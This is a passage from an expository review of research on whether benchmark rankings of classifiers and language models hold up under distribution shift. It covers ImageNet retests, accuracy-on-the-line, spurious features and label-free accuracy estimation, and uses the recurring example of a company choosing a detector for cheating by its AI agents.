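In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages. One set used new Wikipedia passages, and on it they found no evidence that models had overfit to the original test. On the other three, average scores fell by 3.8 points for New York Times articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) list this study among those in which rankings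 transferred well even though absolute scores were fragile.

Another way to test a ranking is to keep the inputs and replace the labels. Many ImageNet photos show several things but have only one label, so a model can be marked wrong for naming something that is in the picture. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reassessed models with new labels. Old and new accuracy had a strong linear relationship among the less accurate half of the models, but the relationship weakened among the more accurate ones. Several top models agreed with the new labels more often than the original ImageNet labels did. Part of a top model's lead on the old test may therefore reflect only how well it reproduces the original labellers' choices.

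Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, review the ImageNet evidence and conclude that it supports claims about the order of models much better than claims about their error rates. That seems right for models several points apart, but both the rebuilt and the relabelled tests give weaker support for the order of the top models, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between.

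### Training again on different data

The new ImageNet photos had the same classes and the same source as the old ones, and the models had all learned from the original training set. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) deliberately removed these similarities. They built a data set the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 examples of each, but chose classes that don't appear in ImageNet. The images came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. They used a language model to compare each caption with the dictionary definition of a class and kept the images whose captions matched best, without having a person check the labels.

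The new data set is much messier than ImageNet, and a classifier trained to tell which of the two an image came from was right 97% of the time. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine network designs from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet to recent ones such as ConvNeXt. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in the same order on both data sets. Their relative gains also matched, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

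Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the number of training runs per design in advance so that they could not keep adjusting the training until the expected order appeared. They let themselves widen the search only if some model failed to train at all. The perfect match in rankings probably still involved some luck. Two pairs of designs had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, and when trained on CIFAR-10, most of the best designs had overlapping error bars. They also note that in earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older data sets, such as Caltech-101.

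ImageNot compares training methods, not finished classifiers. A network trained on ImageNet can't be scored on the ImageNot test because it has never learned the classes. For a company that wants to detect cheating by its AI agents and plans to train a detector on its own labelled runs, ImageNot is a reason to start with a design that has done well elsewhere. If the company plans to download a finished detector instead, the relevant evidence comes from re-tests of fixed classifiers, like those by Recht and colleagues. ImageNot doesn't show that the best detector on someone else's data will be the best on the company's.

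### Language models before and after equal training

The image classifiers on a leaderboard have usually learned from the same training set, but developers of language models use different and often secret data, some of which may closely resemble a particular benchmark. A language model can therefore score well because it is generally capable or because its developer happened to prepare it for that kind of question.

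Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 61 language models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They first ranked the models as released. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so about 24% of model pairs changed order from one benchmark to another. Benchmarks on the same subject agreed only slightly more, with an average tau of 0.55 within mathematics and 0.54 within language understanding.

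They then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, a procedure they call train-before-test. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means only about 12% of model pairs changed order from one benchmark to another. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau between NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, and the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

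Before the extra training, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure had an average tau of 0.78 with the later benchmark rankings. The extra training therefore seems to have revealed existing differences between these models rather than simply made them more alike. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, so text prediction is a poor shortcut for ranking the kind of model most people use.

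None of this helps much if someone uses a model as released. Suppose model A scores 70% on a company's task and model B scores 65%, because A's developer trained it on similar tasks. After the same fine-tuning, A scores 79% and B scores 82%. B is the better choice for a company that will fine-tune, but A is better for one that won't. A's earlier training is a real advantage for the second company, even if it would be unfair when comparing the models' potential, so the relevant tau for that company is still 0.52.

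Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is how to judge whether a model is ready to deploy. They still argue against relying on the benchmark that looks closest to the application, partly because no benchmark matches an application exactly and companies often adapt models anyway. The first reason is sound, but for a company that won't adapt its model, it supports testing on the company's own data. Train-before-test also makes little sense for a trait like cheating, because training every model on the same examples of honest work would change the behaviour the buyer wants to compare.

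### From commonsense benchmarks to related tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined how useful a benchmark ranking is to someone with a different task. They tested 23 language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four popular common-sense benchmarks and on revised versions of all four. They also tested the models on eight tasks that should need common sense, such as working out what a person falsely believes, spotting sarcasm, or judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

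The benchmarks were not much better than chance for choosing a model for one of these tasks. Ranked by accuracy, models moved an average of 5.7 to 6.3 places between a benchmark and a task, depending on the benchmark. Ranked by macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight, they moved 6.4 to 7.3 places. Randomly shuffling the 23 models would move them 7.7 places on average. The benchmark's top three and the task's top three had about one model in common.

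Part of this is noise. One of the tasks has only 31 questions, so a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 9 points, and the order would vary by chance even if the models' true abilities matched perfectly across tasks. The average also hides large differences between tasks. WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, ranked the models much as the false-belief task did, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.88 (1 means identical orders). On a task about what speakers imply, some of the correlations were negative. Matching benchmarks to tasks by subject didn't reliably help. For example, benchmarks of social common sense were not consistently the best predictors of social tasks.

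The models' general ability may explain some of the agreement that did exist. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on benchmarks unrelated to common sense, no correlation remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, this test could easily miss a real relationship.

Differences between the studies help explain the contrast with ImageNet. Gevers and Daelemans changed the task, while the rebuilt ImageNet test kept the task and changed the photos. The ImageNet models also shared the same training photos, and their accuracy spanned about 60 points. A buyer comparing language models by a general benchmark faces a situation much more like the commonsense study.

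### Rewording the questions

Rewording a benchmark's questions can change how it ranks models. Two of the revised benchmarks that Gevers and Daelemans tested are paraphrases of the originals. The paraphrase of Physical IQA, a benchmark about everyday objects, hardly changed the ranking. WinoWhat, a paraphrase of WinoGrande, changed it considerably. Although WinoWhat may be a cleaner test, its correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

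Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, studied rewording in more detail. They gave seven small open models eight sets of questions, with questions such as which of two words rhymes with a third, or whether someone in a story caused an outcome on purpose. They asked each question 20 times in its original form and in 20 rewordings, shuffling the answer options where there were any. People had checked that the prompts still made sense.

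Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 points, and the direction depended on the model. On the rhyming questions, one Llama model scored below its average with the original wording, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored above theirs. The choice of wording can therefore favour one model over another.

On the questions about causes, two pairs of models changed order, one pair from Qwen and one from Gemma. In each pair, the smaller model scored higher on the original wording, but the larger one scored higher when averaged over the rewordings. Only the wording differed, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain the change. But there were only 146 questions, so neither order would necessarily hold on new questions about causes. Overall, rewording changed scores much more often than ranks, and the reversals were between models whose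 scores were already close.

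## Many classifiers compared across many shifts

Recht and colleagues' test sets were close copies of the originals, so the straight lines they found could have been peculiar to those sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern across more than 3,000 trained models and a much wider range of shifts, and usually found it. Later researchers found shifts where classifiers that do better on source data do worse on target data. They also found the same reversal within large subsets of ordinary target sets, even though the full sets show the usual rising line.

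### Plotting source accuracy against target accuracy

To compare classifiers across a shift, researchers train many of them on the same source data, varying the method, settings and amount of training, and test each one on held-out source data and on target data. They then plot each classifier as a point, with target accuracy against source accuracy, and fit a line. If every point lay exactly on a rising line, the source and target rankings would be identical, however far accuracy had fallen. Researchers call a close fit to a rising line "accuracy on the line".

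Miller and colleagues put both axes on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), as in the skill model from the previous section. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. They chose it because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages has to fail somewhere. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 predicts a negative target accuracy for any classifier below 43% on the source. The fits are also much closer on the probit scale. The scale doesn't change the ranking, but it stretches the ends, so 98% and 99% are as far apart as 50% and 61%.

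R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means a perfect fit. Here are some of the results.

| Source data | Target data | Classifiers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with photos from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
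| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places (classifiers pretrained on ImageNet) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places (classifiers trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel machines and random forests fall on the same line as modern neural networks. Training a network for longer, changing its settings or giving it from 1% to 80% of the training images moves it along the line but hardly ever off it. The bounds from Ben-David and colleagues gave no reason to expect this, since they only limit how far target accuracy can differ from source accuracy. The wildlife result for classifiers trained from scratch is much weaker, though, with an R² of 0.536 that leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

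Some shifts showed no useful linear relationship between source and target accuracy. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. The task is to detect whether an image contains tumour. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so source accuracy is close to useless for choosing between them. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation.

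The other clear exceptions came from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Fog gave one of the closest fits, while adding random noise to every pixel gave one of the worst, with an R² of 0.44.

### A model of why the line appears

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model for the line. Two classes are equally common, and each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs of one class scatter around a centre μ and inputs of the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights, θ, and decides by the sign of the weighted sum. If m is the distance from the origin to μ measured along the direction of θ, then

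Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) = m/σ

The shift multiplies the centre by α and the spread by γ. It also moves the centre a distance β in a random direction. Let c be the cosine of the angle between that direction and θ. Then

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + βc/(γσ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier, and the second is the classifier's distance from that line. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so c is close to zero and every classifier lies near the line.

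Suppose α is 0.7, β is 0.5, and γ and σ are both 1. The line then predicts that a classifier with 95% accuracy on the source will get 87.5% on the target. With 100,000 dimensions, the theorem implies that the true figure is within about 0.1 points of this prediction, with a probability of at least 95%. With 100 dimensions, the prediction could be about 3 points off.

The argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that hurts some far more than others. Pretraining on other data can break the assumption too, because those data may contain information about the shift.

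The line also disappears if the shift changes the shape of the scatter as well as its size. If the source data vary a lot in some directions and little in others, equal noise in every direction does most harm to classifiers that rely on the directions with little variation. When Miller and colleagues replaced the equal noise on CIFAR-10 with noise that had the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good support for the model on one corruption. But a new hospital's stain changes particular features that some classifiers use and others ignore, rather than moving the data in a random direction, and the model gives no reason to expect a line there.

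### Effective robustness

If most classifiers lie on a line, a method that raises their source accuracy will usually raise their target accuracy too, even if it does nothing about the shift itself. To separate this gain from robustness to the shift, researchers use effective robustness, which is a classifier's target accuracy minus the target accuracy that the line predicts from its source accuracy. Miller and colleagues credit the term to Taori and colleagues (2020).

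The CIFAR-10 line from the previous section was target accuracy = 1.69 × source accuracy − 72.7%. Suppose classifier A scores 90% on the source and 82% on the target. The line predicts 79.4%, so A's effective robustness is 2.6 points. Classifier B scores 93% and 84%. The line predicts 84.5%, so B's effective robustness is about −0.5 points. B is still the better choice for the target data because its accuracy there is higher.

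Making a classifier worse can even raise its effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. For example, a classifier on the CIFAR-10 line with 95% accuracy on the source has 87.9% on the target. Replacing a random tenth of its answers with random guesses among the ten classes lowers these accuracies to 86.5% and 80.1%. The line predicts a target accuracy of 73.5% for a classifier with 86.5% on the source, so the damaged classifier has an effective robustness of 6.6 points. Effective robustness is useful for studying training methods, but it should never replace target accuracy in a ranking.

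Pretraining was the main thing that moved useful classifiers off the line, though not always. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but those fine-tuned on the wildlife photos followed a different line. ImageNet classifiers applied to CIFAR-10 with no further training also followed their own line, with a smaller drop in accuracy from source to target.

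This matters when the candidates were developed in different ways. Suppose a company compares a cheating detector trained on its own labelled runs with a general language model prompted to act as a judge. The trained detector may be ahead on the source runs partly because it has learned details specific to those runs, and the language model may lose less accuracy when the runs change. A line fitted to trained detectors can't be used to predict how those two will rank on the new runs.

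### Close competitors

Miller and colleagues suggest that where the pattern holds, the best model on the source is also the best choice for the shifted data. This is right for classifiers whose scores are far apart, but scatter around the line can easily change the order of the leading models when their scores are close.

Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and each classifier's target accuracy differs from it by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two such amounts has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so two classifiers g points apart on the source keep their order with probability Φ(g/√2).

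| Gap on the source | Chance of the same order on the target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64% |
| 1 point | 76% |
| 2 points | 92% |
| 5 points | 99.98% |

A half-point lead is weak evidence of the order here, since guessing would get the order right 50% of the time. A steeper line makes the order more likely to hold, because it widens the gap while the scatter stays the same. With the CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69, the chance for a half-point gap rises to 72%.

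R² hides this because it depends on the range of the classifiers' accuracies. If their source accuracies are spread evenly over 40 points, the 1-point scatter gives an R² of 0.99. If the plot includes only the classifiers within 3 points of the best, the same scatter gives an R² of 0.43. The narrow range among Recht and colleagues' top 11 CIFAR-10 classifiers probably lowered Kendall's tau in the same way. Part of the scatter may be sampling noise from a small target test, and a larger test would show how much of it is real.

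The strong version of the claim, conjectured by Miller and colleagues, is that for shifts such as the rebuilt test sets, every classifier trained in the ordinary way on the source data has a target accuracy within 1 percentage point of the curve. Even if this is true, two classifiers can still swap places when the curve predicts target accuracies less than 2 points apart, which is common on leaderboards.

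### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a pattern that predicts the class in the source data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. The animal's shape predicts the class correctly for 85% of photos, both in the source data and elsewhere, while the background, grass or sand, does so for 95% of source photos. The table compares classifiers that use the background for different shares of the photos and the shape for the rest.

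| Share judged by background | Source accuracy | Target accuracy if the background is right 40% of the time | Target accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 87% | 76% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 93% | 49% | 89% |

In the third column the ranking is exactly reversed (an inverse correlation), so anyone who chose by source accuracy would pick the worst classifier on the list.

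Researchers had long known that more accurate models could in principle do worse after a shift, but the large comparisons hadn't reported it. In 2022 Wenzel and colleagues found rising lines on only some of their many datasets, yet saw no such case. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) argued that the way researchers chose their models had hidden these cases.

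They went back to Camelyon17 and took ten copies of a network that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points, or seeds. For each copy, they retrained only the last layer, using ten new seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features, to get classifiers whose behavior varies more.

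In nearly all of the ten copies, the ordinary classifiers with higher source accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. Their source accuracies covered a narrow range, and in some cases the pattern is visible only in enlarged plots. The pattern is obvious among the deliberately varied classifiers, which covered a wider range. Among these, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with source accuracy and then fell.

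Teney and colleagues then showed how an analysis can miss the inverse relation. They kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together. The points formed a vertical band, with similar source accuracies and very different target accuracies, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Most of the inverse relation had come from differences in the number of passes, so holding that number constant removed most of it, and differences between the ten copies hid the rest.

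Choosing models by source accuracy has the same effect. Many robustness studies tune every method for the best source accuracy before comparing target accuracies. If high target accuracy requires giving up some source accuracy, this tuning discards the models that would show the trade-off. Teney and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built to study shortcuts, whose creators found no correlation, positive or negative, between source and target accuracy. They had tuned every method to 98–99% source accuracy, which left almost no range in which a correlation could appear.

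Four of five more datasets showed inverse correlations, to varying degrees. On one for classifying arXiv papers by subject over time, and on another of birds against land and water backgrounds, the trade-off appeared both between stages of training and between training methods. Teney and colleagues also found it in other people's published results. On three benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another, models that did better on the source did worse on the target. Question answering, where the shift was milder, showed the usual positive relation.

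The Camelyon17 result compares versions of the same network at different stages of training, so it bears mostly on when to stop training and is weaker evidence against source rankings than it may sound. The trade-off between methods matters more to someone choosing between finished classifiers from different developers. Teney and colleagues accept that they can't say how common inverse correlations are, but their evidence shows that a positive correlation can't be assumed on a new task.

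More training data may not help. If cows usually stand on grass in the source, a million more photos from the same source will have the same bias. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can also produce an inverse correlation. The 2024 version adds that larger datasets don't remove the effect and may make it worse.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcuts intact

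On many benchmarks for distribution shift, models that score higher on the original data also score higher on the shifted data, which is odd if shortcuts can reverse a ranking. It is also odd that methods designed to avoid shortcuts don't score best on these benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets that each contain several kinds of data, and found that ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as the best specialised methods.

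Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, explain both facts by the benchmarks' lack of any shift that makes shortcuts harmful. In the last column of the cow table, the background is still right for 90% of target photos, so a classifier that relies on it more does better on both sets, and a method that taught classifiers to ignore backgrounds would do worse. The paper calls such a benchmark misspecified because it fails to measure whether classifiers avoid harmful shortcuts, which is its purpose.

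They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains one such condition: the features that don't cause the class must either reverse their correlation with it in the target data or become sufficiently noisier as signals of it. In the cow example, a background that is right 40% of the time has reversed its correlation. But the ranking flips whenever the background is right less than 85% of the time, because it is then less reliable than the shape. At 70%, the background would still be a useful clue by itself, but classifiers that relied on it would rank lower.

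Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case that such datasets would miss. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will score well on old records but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

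The argument weakens the case for trusting source rankings in general, because benchmarks in which shortcuts keep working can't show that rankings survive when shortcuts stop working. But "misspecified" judges a benchmark for only one purpose. The satellite images show a real shift over time, and someone who will classify next year's images can reasonably rely on that line. Stanford HAI reports that the team advises preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line. That is sensible for testing whether a method avoids shortcuts, but it would be a bad way to estimate how often rankings reverse, since it selects the datasets where reversals are most likely.

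### Reversals inside a target set

Classifiers with higher source accuracy can have higher accuracy on a target set as a whole but lower accuracy on many of its inputs. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program called OODSelect to find such inputs. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 classifiers and recorded which target inputs each one classified correctly. OODSelect then searched for the subset of a fixed size on which source and target accuracy had the lowest correlation. Because it could not try every subset, it gave each input a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights step by step.

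They counted a subset as reversed if its Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was −0.3 or lower. The table shows the largest reversed subsets they list for four target sets. It also gives Spearman rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the classifiers.

| Target set | Largest reversed subset | Pearson, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Rank correlation, full set |
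|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.90 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.81 |

On three sets of ordinary photos and drawings, the reversed subsets made up between 6% and 30% of the target. Only the chest X-rays therefore support the claim that a reversed subset can exceed half of the target set. That result is strong, because a subset of 50,000 X-rays (70% of the target) still had a rank correlation of −0.87.

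Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlations leaves their conclusions unchanged, but the rank correlation on Hospital 5's largest subset is positive. A minority of classifiers with extreme accuracies could make the linear correlation negative while the rank correlation stays positive. The largest subset they list for that hospital with a rank correlation below −0.3 has 15,000 images, about 10% of the target.

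### Whether the chosen subsets are fair evidence

A program that searches for subsets where the ranking reverses will find some. Detectors A and B from the section on theory disagreed on 200 of 1,000 runs, with A right on 150 of those and B on 50. If we remove 101 of the runs that only A got right, B leads by one run on the remaining 899. The ranking then reverses on 90% of the data, but only because we chose which runs to remove, so with two classifiers the size of such a subset is not evidence of a meaningful reversal.

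Reversing the order of hundreds of classifiers with a single subset is much harder, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues took several precautions. Most importantly, they divided the classifiers at random. The program chose inputs using 60% of them, the researchers picked the program's settings using another 20%, and they report correlations for the last 20%, which the search did not use. A subset that only fit chance features of the first group would not have reversed the order of the last group.

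A random split can still put near-identical networks on both sides. They therefore repeated the chest X-ray test with architecture families kept apart, for example by choosing inputs with one family and checking them on another. The strength of the correlation changed, but the conclusion held.

They also compared the selected inputs with random subsets and with the hardest inputs, meaning those that classifiers most often got wrong. Reasonably large random subsets kept the positive correlation. The hardest inputs mostly gave correlations near zero, as one would expect if their labels were wrong. Hospital 5 is again an exception. Its 2,500 hardest images had a rank correlation of −0.74, while the 2,500 images the program selected had one of 0.26, so difficulty and reversal are not clearly separate there.

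Finally, they checked whether the selected images had anything in common. The program chose each size of subset separately, yet the smaller subsets overlapped with the larger ones more than chance would explain. For the chest X-rays, where patient records were available, the 55,000 selected images had nearly the same share of healthy patients as the full set (39% against 38%), so a change in prevalence doesn't explain the result. A larger share of patients were in the category "other pleural conditions" (68% against 61%), a real difference but too small to let a hospital identify the patients for whom the ranking fails. For the photo datasets, the researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, and the answers were inconsistent.

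These checks test held-out classifiers on the same X-rays. The order of the new classifiers also reverses, which is good evidence that the classifiers share a shortcut. The checks don't show whether the order would reverse on new X-rays of the same kind, because nobody has a rule for recognising that kind in advance. The reversal also doesn't extend to every classifier. General vision-language models, used without training on the source data, kept positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against calling those models robust, since the source and target images may be equally familiar or equally unfamiliar to them.

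A hospital whose patients resemble the full target set should still choose the classifier that leads on the source, because the correlation on that target set is 0.84. The subsets matter to a hospital with a different mix of patients, because an overall lead holds under every reweighting of the groups only if it holds within each group. Here it doesn't hold in at least one large group, and the average over the target set did not show this.

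## Estimating the new ranking from unlabelled data

A hospital choosing between chest X-ray classifiers usually has plenty of its own X-rays, but a radiologist has to check the classifiers' answers. Similarly, a company comparing cheating detectors has thousands of runs from its agents, but someone has to read each one to label it. The hospital and the company each have labelled source data, unlabelled target data, and every classifier's outputs on both. Unlabelled data can't determine the ranking without an assumption about the shift, so the reliability of each method below depends on how well its assumption holds.

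### Reweighting the source data

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Each source example gets a weight equal to how much more common its input is in the target data:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

The weighted average of a classifier's source errors then estimates its target error. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, uses this estimate to choose models without target labels.

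Of the two classifiers from the section on theory, A is right on 95% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones, while B is right on 92% and 75%. Suppose the source test set has 900 easy inputs and 100 hard ones, and 30% of target inputs are hard. Each easy input then gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78, and each hard one gets 0.3/0.1 = 3.

A: (0.78 × 855 + 3 × 60) / 1,000 = 84.5%

B: (0.78 × 828 + 3 × 75) / 1,000 = 86.9%

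The weighted estimates match the earlier table and put B ahead, but the evidence is weak because 100 hard inputs now carry 30% of the weight. If A and B disagree on 35 of the hard inputs and 63 of the easy ones, B's 2.4-point lead has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

Real inputs rarely fall into two groups with known shares, so a common solution is to train another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, an input with a predicted 75% chance of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

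Weighting can't correct for inputs that never occur in the source, where p_source(x) is zero, because there are no source examples to weight. Suppose a fifth of the company's runs use a web browser and none of the source runs did. The weighted estimate then describes only the other four fifths. If A leads by 2 points on those, B is better overall when its lead on the browser runs exceeds 8 points. The source data can't rule this out, and the software may still return a plausible percentage.

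### Counting confident predictions

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed, uses a classifier's own confidence. Suppose detector A is right on 850 of 1,000 labelled source runs.

1. Sort the source runs by A's confidence in its answer, and find the cut-off that 850 of them exceed. Say it is 0.72.
2. Run A on 10,000 unlabelled target runs and count how many exceed 0.72. Say 7,800 do.
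3. The estimate of A's target accuracy is 78%.

A got some of the 850 runs above the confidence cut-off wrong and some of the runs below it right. The cut-off makes these two groups equal in size on the source data, and the method assumes that they stay equal on the target data.

Suppose B's estimate, calculated the same way, is 80%, which is also its true accuracy. On the target runs, A gives confident wrong answers 2% of the time and unconfident right answers 6% of the time. A's true accuracy is therefore 78 − 2 + 6 = 82%, so the estimates rank A and B in the wrong order.

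Estimates from the best version of Garg and colleagues' method were off by an average of only 0.8 points on natural shifts from ImageNet and 2.7 points on satellite images. When the target contained subtypes of each class that the source lacked, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore a problem for this method too, even though it doesn't divide by how often they occur in the source.

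Even the smaller errors can put classifiers that perform similarly in the wrong order. If the errors in two classifiers' estimates were independent and normally distributed, with an average size of 2.7 points, the estimates would correctly order classifiers 2 points apart only about 66% of the time. In practice, the two estimates probably share some error, which cancels out when they are compared, but we can't tell how much from the accuracy of the estimates alone.

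### Agreement on the line

Measuring how often two classifiers agree requires no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted the agreement of pairs of neural networks on target data against their agreement on source data, using the same probit scale as Miller and colleagues. When the networks' accuracies lay close to a line, the pairs' agreement rates did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies formed no clear line, as with the Camelyon17 tissue images, the agreement rates didn't either (R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement).

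We can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the agreement line is

Φ⁻¹(target) = 0.857 × Φ⁻¹(source) − 0.205

A network with 95% source accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. The line converts this to 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to labelled accuracies gives 87.9%.

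This simple version can't produce a new ranking, because it applies the same rising line to every network's source accuracy, which preserves the networks' order. It is still useful as a check, because Baek and colleagues advise choosing the model with the best source accuracy if the agreement rates form a clear line.

Their fuller version can change the order because it also uses how often each pair of networks agrees on the target data. A network that agrees with the others less than the line predicts gets a lower estimate. The average error was about 2 points or less on seven of the eight shifts with a clear line, and about 5 points on the tissue images and wildlife photos.

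The fuller version penalises disagreement with the majority, which is a mistake when the majority is wrong. If B, C and D all rely on a shortcut that has stopped working and A doesn't, A will disagree with the others and look worse. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a general form of this problem. If all the models receive an input only through a shared representation, the same pattern of outputs can be consistent with a wide range of accuracies, in some cases anything from 0% to 100%.

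*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well models read eye charts. Across eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the majority answer correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.998). But most answers on most charts were correct. The models also shared a bias towards answering "right", which was the correct answer for every symbol on one chart. On a chart where every symbol faced left, the same bias could have made the majority wrong.

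Language models share errors often enough to be a concern. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 questions in one benchmark on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one. The questions may have been hard, but an estimate based on agreement would be wrong either way.

Baek and colleagues found that the two lines match only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that copies fine-tuned from one large model can agree too often on target data. Starting each copy with a different random final layer gave the closest match between the lines.

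If the definition of cheating changes, this check will not show it, because every detector's outputs, and therefore the agreement line, stay the same.

### How well label-free scores rank classifiers

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 label-free scores rank classifiers. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each of three of these scores and true performance.

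| Target data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Thresholded confidence ranked classifiers almost perfectly on the two rebuilt tests, but source accuracy alone already does that. The method failed on noise and tissue images, where Miller and colleagues had found source accuracy to be a poor guide. This is unsurprising, since the method uses source accuracy to set its cut-off. The study didn't include plain source accuracy among its 12 scores, so it doesn't show how much any of them adds to source accuracy.

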